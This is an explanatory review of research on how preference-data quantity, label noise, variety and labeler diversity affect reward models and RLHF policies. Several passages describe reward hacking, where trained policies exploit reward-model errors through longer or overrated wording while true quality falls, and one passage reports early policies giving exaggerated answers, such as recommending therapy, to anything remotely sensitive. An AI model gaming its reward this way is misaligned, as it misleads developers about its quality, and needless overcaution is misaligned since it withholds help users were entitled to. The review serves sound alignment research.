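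To test this, they fitted a formula that predicted each choice from the gap between the reward model's scores and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. Adjusting for style in this way lowered the loss for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, by a growing amount as training continued, but made almost no difference for the trained annotators. Even after the adjustment, more data brought no lasting improvement on any of the three tests, which suggests that style was not the whole problem. Wang and colleagues leave open why the improvement did not last.

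Measuring loss instead of accuracy could also have been misleading, because growing overconfidence raises the loss even if the model chooses the same responses. However, the formula rescaled the score gaps to fit the test labels, which should have corrected for overconfidence. The improvement still stopped after this correction.

Noisy labels seem an unlikely explanation, because more forum data also did not help on HelpSteer2, where several annotators had judged each response under quality controls. The most likely remaining explanation is that Stack Exchange voters judge answers by different criteria from the people and models in these tests. When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to choose the best of 256 responses, the results varied with the judge's instructions. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge is told to value concise answers, scores improved until about 10 million training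 pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the AI judge is asked only for the best answer "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. The two tests also use different prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The forum data did teach the models something about subjective preferences. When Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model further on only 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, it predicted 66.7% of Chatbot Arena users' choices after adjusting for style, compared with 64.8% without the forum training. That advantage shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8 when the further training used 800,000 comparisons, so forum votes apparently help more when there are fewer labels.

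### Better on its own test, no better elsewhere

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured both kinds of result for the same reward models. They used four public datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback (AI feedback), SafeRLHF (safety), and a set of Chatbot Arena votes. The datasets had between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons, and the reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

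On held-out comparisons from the same dataset, more training data generally helped. SafeRLHF gave the largest gains, averaging 2.4–4.7% per doubling depending on the model. At the other extreme, 10–25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach more than 95% of the full dataset's accuracy. The rest of the data still improved accuracy, at a rate close to what Stiennon and colleagues found. If the full dataset gave an accuracy of 70%, the missing 5% would be 3.5 points, gained over two or three doublings.

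The results were very different on RewardBench, a public test of reward models that covers chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety. More data did not help for most datasets in most of these categories, and it sometimes hurt. The source of the data mattered more. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave a better result than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

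With enough data, a reward model can improve outside its own dataset. WorldPM's models improved on several tests unrelated to their training data, including the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. But Wang and colleagues had at least 75 times as much data as the largest dataset here, and their largest model was ten times the size. On objective questions, their smallest model did not improve and their 7-billion-parameter model improved only slightly, and on only some of the tests, so Shen and colleagues' reward models may have been too small to benefit on reasoning.

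### How much do wrong labels matter?

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training comparisons. The reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

That description is too generous for the lower end of the range. If a reward model's best accuracy was 70%, random guessing would already keep 71% of it, because guessing is right half the time. One 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF kept 79% of its best accuracy, which in this example would mean an accuracy of 55% and the loss of three-quarters of the gain over chance. Keeping 95% would mean an accuracy of about 67%, which is a small loss for so many wrong labels. In most of the results, the model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy.

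A reward model can stay accurate despite random labeling errors because they rarely change which response most labels favor. If 90% of labelers prefer A, swapping 30% of the labels at random leaves 66% in favor of A. The reward model should then still score A higher, but by a smaller margin. Shen and colleagues saw this in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as the share of swapped labels grew.

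However, the smaller majority is harder to detect. A's lead falls from 80 points to 32, or 40% of its original size. Because the precision of an estimate grows with the square root of the number of labels, a developer would need about six times as many labels to measure the smaller lead equally well. Random errors therefore have much the same effect as shrinking the dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports the idea that random errors slow learning without changing its basic pattern. In simulations with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, one formula fitted the gains in gold reward well even when the labels were noisy.

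Noisy labels can also be worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but removing them still made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

More data cannot correct errors that most labelers share. If they regularly choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, a larger dataset will train the reward model to do the same more reliably. Its measured accuracy will even rise if the same labelers label the test set. Experiments that swap labels at random don't measure the effect of these shared errors.

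### Which test, and whose preferences?

Differences between the test sets explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Meta's helpfulness model correctly predicted the preferred response in 63% of Meta's own comparisons, 72% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 80% of a set based on Reddit votes. Since the same model produced all three figures, a difference of 17 points between two studies need not mean that either had a better reward model or more useful data. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, chose among their reward models using only test comparisons on which labelers were highly confident, whereas Meta's average included pairs on which labelers were unsure.

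The gain from more data is easier to compare, but only between tests of the same kind. If the test comparisons come from the same labelers and the same sort of prompts as the training data, accuracy usually rises by a point or more each time the data doubles. On a test from elsewhere, accuracy rises only to the extent that the training and test labelers want the same things and the model can judge them. The choice of training source can then matter more than several doublings. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 comparisons from a single forum, its RewardBench accuracy was 84% with Stack Exchange, 77% with Reddit and 69% with Quora.

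The 72-billion-parameter model was also trained on three standard preference datasets without any forum data. The table gives its style-adjusted accuracy on three tests. For the instruction-following test, a program had checked which of the two responses did what the prompt asked.

| Training data | Comparisons | Chatbot Arena users' choices | Which response followed the instruction | Which response was less harmful |
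|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 59.2% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 60.6% | 69.6% |
| RLHFlow's collection | 800,000 | 68.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% |

The reward model's accuracy at identifying which response had followed the instruction rose 5 points with more than 100 times as many comparisons, or about 0.7 points per doubling. The model was still wrong more than a third of the time, and its accuracy at judging harm fell 9 points. The three datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so their size may not have caused either change.

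## How much of the reward model's gain reaches the trained model?

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better responses. Doubling the preference data usually adds about a point to the reward model's accuracy on similar comparisons, but the policy may improve by more or less than this gain suggests. Accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of responses, while training a policy or picking the best of N responses favors the highest-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates most.

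Suppose a response's score equals its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. This reward model would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. If best-of-N selected a response scoring 2 points above average, its expected quality would be only 1 point above average, because half of the variation in scores is error. If the errors were larger and the accuracy were 70%, raising it to 71% would increase the quality gained by about 4% for any N.

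In practice the gain reverses. Errors of this kind can't cause that reversal. They only shrink the gain, because a higher score still means a better response on average.

### True quality rises, then falls

To measure overoptimization, where higher scores stop bringing better responses, Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked both the small model's score and the gold reward.

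The small model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here *a* sets how fast quality rises at first and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-N, quality peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at N = 32, where the KL divergence is 2.5, it would return to its starting level at a KL divergence of 10, or N of about 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

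One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a 12-million-parameter reward model, was a sponge. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold reward is fallible too. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions are much more erratic than the averages that the formulas describe.

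Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy moves away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. If the reward model has learned to favor length, for example, the policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimization. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to exploit, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline with that method at high KL divergence.

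More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, where reward models began to beat guessing. The average loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, against 0.693 for guessing. The gold reward of the best of 1,000 responses showed the same threshold. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons to reach the threshold, but this finding contradicted other results at OpenAI and may be peculiar to the setup.

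Gao and colleagues found a clean formula for how *a* and *b* change with the size of the reward model, but none for how they change with the amount of data above the threshold. They did find weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons give about the same gold reward, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

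*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

They derived it from a simplified model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of the pool suitable as answers. Labelers compare M pairs without knowing which prompts will come up later. The starting policy picks among the suitable responses without regard to their reward, so it earns the average. The trained policy can use all the comparisons, and its gain Δ over the starting policy obeys

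$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with K comes from the cost of moving away from the starting policy. To earn more than the average, the trained policy has to shift probability toward responses with high rewards, which are exponentially rare under a bell curve. A standard inequality turns this into a limit that holds for every positive number *t*:

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

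The limit is tightest at *t* = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). Quadrupling the KL budget therefore at most doubles the gain.

The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2*p*M suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact reward of every response in them, the policy could do no better than pick the best of the 2*p*M suitable ones. The best of *m* draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of picking an average response when nothing better is available. Noisy labels reveal less than exact rewards, so the same limit applies.

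Take *p* = 0.01 and a KL budget large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2*p*M) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45σ |
| 100,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39σ |

The first hundredfold increase raises the limit by 37% and the next by 21%.

The KL budget should therefore grow with log(*p*M). With 10,000 comparisons, a KL divergence above 5.3 can't raise the limit and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. A developer who then collected a million comparisons but kept K at 5.3 would still be limited to 3.26σ. In best-of-N, where the KL divergence is about log N − 1, N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, from about 550 to about 54,000 in this example.

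The limit levels off as K grows but never falls, because it describes the best possible use of the comparisons. The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from optimizing too strongly against an imperfect reward model.

Aouad and colleagues also showed that a gain of this general form is attainable. If labelers compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, a policy that picks the highest-ranked suitable response gains roughly

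$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

when the numbers are large. For a million comparisons and *p* = 0.01, this is about 2.3σ, only half the upper limit of 4.45σ. The two expressions come within a factor of √2 of each other as M grows, so the theory is better at predicting how the gain grows than how large it is.

The theory's weakest assumption is that a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. Real reward models are useful because they can score text that nobody has compared. The fraction *p* accounts for some of this generalization, since the same comparisons help with more prompts when *p* is larger, but nobody can measure *p* for a real dataset.

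### Does the law fit real reward models?

Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold rewards. They had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model labeled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward for each reward model.

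The table shows how much of the variation in this peak each formula explains for the smallest reward model, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them.

| The gain grows with | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

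The poor fit of a straight line is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply. The evidence for the square root of log M is much weaker. It fits clearly better than log M only for the two larger reward models with exact labels. For the smallest reward model, a statistical test can't distinguish the two fits, and with noisy labels log M fits very slightly better. The choice matters for anyone planning a bigger dataset. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the gain made between 600 and 300,000 if the square root is right, and 74% if log M is right.

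The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve combines the effect of more labels with that of more varied prompts. They found each peak by checking the gold reward at many values of N. A developer without a gold reward would have to guess when to stop and would usually end up below the peak.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies either. They used best-of-N and a method that reweights existing responses as ideal reinforcement learning would, and the two gave similar results. They leave tests with human labels and real policy training to future work.

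Actual reinforcement learning falls short of this ideal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest average reward that any policy can reach at a given KL divergence. Under the KL penalty, the logarithm of the change that the best policy makes to a response's probability is r/β minus a constant. Averaging this over the new policy's responses and again over the old policy's, then subtracting, gives

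$$\text{gain} = \beta\,\big[\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi)\,\big]$$

For rewards that follow a bell curve, this equals σ√(2K), the same limit as before, but for other rewards the value differs. On a summarization task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to the limit. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, stayed well below it.

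Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. In their experiments, reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N, and they concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Aouad and colleagues' rule for setting K therefore doesn't carry over directly from best-of-N to PPO.

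### Why policy training levels off

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters to see which parts of RLHF benefit from more computation. One experiment trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's scores for the policy's responses rose steadily throughout, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then barely changed. The prompts had no human labels, so the experiment shows a limit on how much the policy can gain from a fixed reward model. Adding comparisons might still have improved the reward model itself.

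A better reward model did help, but modestly. Before reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Responses sampled per prompt | With the 9-billion-parameter reward model | With the 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The improvement was much larger when the researchers used the same reward models to pick the best of several responses. The reward models could evidently identify better answers than the trained policy learned to write.

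Larger policies gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. This is partly to be expected, because a larger policy starts with better answers and has less room to improve. Still, it suggests that developers can't expect a fixed set of comparisons to help each new, stronger model as much as the last.

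Most of Hou and colleagues' tests use questions with right answers, and their reward model learned mathematics and programming from correctness labels instead of comparisons. The results differed in their one test of open-ended chat, where the smaller reward model produced the better policy and sampling 16 responses per prompt made the policy worse. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had learned the noise in the human preference data.

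Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) reached the same plateau with far more prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added 5 million new prompts to an existing 1 million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined. Their reinforcement learning also did no better than picking the best of five responses from the starting model, a method that moves the policy very little (a KL divergence of at most 0.81).

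The new prompts' scores helped explain why. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model judged the response better than a reference answer. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the reference and had picked up wording patterns that the reward model overrated. This problem was more common and more serious at higher scores. The policy's responses also became steadily less varied, which left it fewer alternatives to learn from.

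Shen, Liu and colleagues then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and began training with programming and mathematics, where results could be checked by programs or against known answers. This did work better than training on the original million prompts. Extra prompts apparently help when the reward model can still distinguish good responses to them from bad ones.

### Can a test of the reward model predict the policy?

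Training a policy is expensive, so developers would like to choose a reward model from its score on a public test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test and checks whether it works. For most questions, the reward model must score the one good response above three others, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The questions cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and a further set contains questions with several correct answers.

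The test predicts best-of-N well. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the test score and the quality of the best of 16 responses was 0.87. For reinforcement learning, the researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same version of Tulu 3, an open model. That version averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. The table shows five of the runs. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

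| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

A terrible reward model ruins the policy, but raising the reward model's score above about 50 made no visible difference to PPO. More surprisingly, the reward models in the last two rows used the same comparisons and training settings and differed only in the model they were built from, yet the Llama version, which scored higher on the test and was better for best-of-N, produced almost no improvement with PPO. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share the same pretrained model, so a fairly small difference in later training was enough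 to cause this. Reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, also did worse than expected from their scores. Four other measures of reward models showed the same pattern.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them, because it makes responses more or less likely according to how far their scores are from the average. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten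 times longer. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, again using a large reward model (the "gold reward") in place of human judgment. One of their reward models was perfectly accurate by construction, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range. The policy improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first few passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training directly on the gold reward.

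As training continued, gold reward leveled off sooner with less accurate reward models and sometimes fell. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer a developer trains. After one pass, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance alone and at 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a handful of reward models, including the artificial one.

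This helps explain several results that seem to conflict. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that more accurate reward models generally lead to better policies, but that policies can differ widely at the same accuracy and that the relationship is weaker for PPO than for best-of-N. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting policies among the top reward models, so a benchmark can be useless for ranking the best reward models even if it separates bad ones from decent ones.

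Newer papers look for measures of a reward model that better predict the quality of the policy trained with it. In experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose partly because the policy's answers got longer. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed stable and the resulting policy was better. Resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more than the RewardBench score. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their accuracy alone predicted the policy's quality poorly, but a score that also reflected whether the reasons were sound had a 0.947 correlation with policy quality on one benchmark.

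Malik and colleagues advise developers who use PPO to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers can apply the recipe to a model from the same lineage as their policy, with prompts similar to those used to train the policy.

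## Does variety in prompts, responses and labelers matter more than quantity?

A reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data, so a developer must choose which comparisons to collect as well as how many. The best way to separate the effects of these two choices is to compare datasets of equal size. Anthropic did this for responses in 2022, but the evidence on prompts and labelers is less direct.

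### Fresh responses from better models

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), labelers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models about anything they wanted help with. At each turn, they saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic selected labelers for the quality of their writing and conversation rather than for agreement with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

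The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches, each with better responses than the last. The final column shows how accurately one reward model, trained on all three, predicted held-out choices from each batch.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N from the starting model, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
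| RLHF policies, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Labelers clearly preferred the policies trained with Anthropic's third batch of data, although it made the helpfulness data only 23% larger, or 0.3 of a doubling. Anthropic had seen a roughly constant gain per doubling with the first two batches, so an increase this small should have made little difference. At the rate that Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries, it would add about a third of a point.

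Those policies also had better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches, for the same total. They trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model, which dataset size can't explain.

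The experiment is strong evidence that 44,000 varied comparisons can be more useful than 44,000 from a single weak model. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from on-policy data, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N. The batches also differed in more than their responses, since labelers kept writing new prompts during the project, and Bai and colleagues think labeler quality probably improved. Meta later used a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2.

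### Why old comparisons wear out

Another experiment by Bai and colleagues shows why fresh data helps. They split the comparisons from the first two batches in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with both. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so the policy was exploiting errors peculiar to one half of the data. This happened less with larger reward models. The test can't detect errors that both halves share, so it probably understates the problem.

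The scores diverged where the reward model had few examples. Comparisons of a weak model's responses mostly train a reward model to distinguish decent answers from poor ones. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward very high scores, where the reward model must rank several good answers. New comparisons of the policy's own responses provide labels for these cases. Because reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, Anthropic collected data from several versions of the policy at once.

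When collecting the harmlessness data, labelers kept choosing the more harmful response, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and after the first turn the data contained no examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Without such examples, some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised other developers to have labelers choose the better response.

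Fresh comparisons are also harder to learn from. Accuracy fell from 74% to 67%, probably because two good responses tend to have similar scores, the data contains fewer good responses, and the differences between them are subtler. If these accuracies were also the shares of labelers who favored the better response, its lead would shrink from 48 points to 34, and measuring the smaller lead equally well would take about twice as many labels. A developer with a better policy therefore needs more comparisons as well as newer ones.

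### Which pairs teach a reward model most?

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies two properties that determine how quickly a reward model learns. The first is the margin, the gap between two responses' scores under the reward function implied by the data. A reward model still ranks a pair correctly if its error is smaller than the margin. The second is connectivity, or how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. Poor connectivity makes the errors larger.

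These properties can conflict. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same researchers study a common way to build preference data: a model writes N responses to a prompt, and the best becomes the chosen response. Let *F* be the share of the model's responses that a given response equals or beats. If the rejected response is an independent random draw and there are very many possible responses, the margin between responses A and B is

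$$(N-1)\,\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

If one response beats 80% of the others and another beats 60%, the margin between them is 0.29 with N = 2, so the better response wins only 57% of their comparisons in the data. With N = 16, the margin is 4.3 and the better response wins 99% of them.

But a large N leaves out most of the range of response quality. If the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one comes from the same N, both fall in the worse half of the model's output only when all N do. This happens for one prompt in 4 with N = 2 and one in 65,536 with N = 16. With a large N, the reward model therefore gets almost no training in ranking mediocre responses.

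Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. In a synthetic experiment with about 131,000 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. With real prompts and responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a large N helped when there were few pairs, and a small N caught up as the data grew but never overtook it. For example, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

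This fourfold saving in labels depends on counting the choice of the best of 16 responses as a single label. Finding the best by knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons per prompt, or about 31,000 for all 2,048 prompts. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that a tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds. Even four comparisons per prompt would erase the saving. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

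The theory also gives a reason to keep some mediocre responses, because the margin between two responses grows when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing how often responses of different quality appeared in the training data. For safety, where the reward model must separate harmful from acceptable responses, extra low-scoring responses raised accuracy and extra high-scoring ones sharply reduced it. Too many high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy for grade-school mathematics and general requests.

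This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic added better responses to a dataset that had few of them and kept a third of the weaker ones. The useful range depends on which distinctions the reward model will have to make. However, Pukdee and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train policies.

### Are more prompts better?

The source of the prompts can matter more than their number. Training on a million FLAN and T0 examples produced worse results than training on InstructGPT's much smaller dataset. Pukdee and colleagues made a similar comparison for reward models. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained a simple reward model on each set, using the same Llama model's internal representations. They tested all the reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, using a strong reward model to supply the correct answers.

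| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP: Reddit posts | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback: general instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

If each doubling of the data adds 1.1 points, closing the 8-point gap between the first and last rows would take more than 100 times as much data. UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt, so the result reflects the relevance of the data more than its variety. The Reddit data is more informative about variety. It had the smallest margins but still beat both safety-related datasets, apparently because it covered more of the distinctions in the test.

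Prompts for reinforcement learning are much cheaper to collect than comparisons, but Shen, Liu and colleagues gained nothing from adding 5 million new prompts to their original 1 million. The new prompts came mainly from public sources and covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and creative writing. The original set already included all of these, so the new prompts may not have added much variety.

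Their remedy, called Pre-PPO, selects prompts before the main training run and adds only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new ones to the original million. Because typical scores differ between kinds of task, the researchers adjust the scores within each kind before choosing. A low score means that the policy can still improve on that prompt and is not yet exploiting flaws in the reward model.

Shen, Liu and colleagues got better performance when they kept 10% of the new prompts (about 500,000) than when they kept 20% (1 million) or 50% (2.5 million). They conclude that good prompts are scarce. But each increase also added prompts with higher scores, which the policy tended to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show that more prompts of the same quality would have hurt performance.

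The larger model (about 150 billion parameters) gained 1.4 points on the harder of two test sets. Selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 points, and starting with programming and mathematics accounted for the rest. In a human evaluation, the full method raised the overall score from 64.4 to 67.6, but the score for following instructions rose only from 46.7 to 48.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

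The kind of feedback explains part of this pattern. On tasks where programs checked the answers, test scores improved throughout training. Where the reward model compared responses with a known correct answer, scores improved for about 2,800 steps. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, where the reward model had only a good sample response for reference, scores improved for about 2,100 steps and then declined. On these tasks, it gave clearly different scores only to responses whose wording differed a lot, so the policy could learn broad stylistic differences but not fine ones, and adding prompts would not change that.

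Language models can write prompts too. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained their policies on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 that a language model wrote by imitating good human examples. The policies learned about equally fast from both kinds, and the researchers combined them for greater variety.

### Who does the choosing?

Most early preference data came from a few dozen people, so developers could learn little from it about what everyone else prefers. Two later projects recruited far more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples of 300 each that roughly matched the British and American populations. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has labelers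 from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares both with Anthropic's public data. It counts each choice a labeler made as one comparison, although labelers for the two newer datasets chose among up to four responses at a time.

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Labelers | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
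| Median comparisons per labeler | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

PRISM's participants talked to 21 language models. Some conversations were about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. They rated each response on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ranking of the models depended on who was asked and what they discussed. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

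Subject matter doesn't explain all the disagreement. For example, fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked some version of "Does God exist?" but preferred different responses.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how much it matters whom a developer asks by letting small groups choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 made worse choices for the population than groups of 100. Among Americans, a group of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than a representative group of 100. A group of 100 white people made worse choices for people who were not white, even though its choices were slightly better for the average American.

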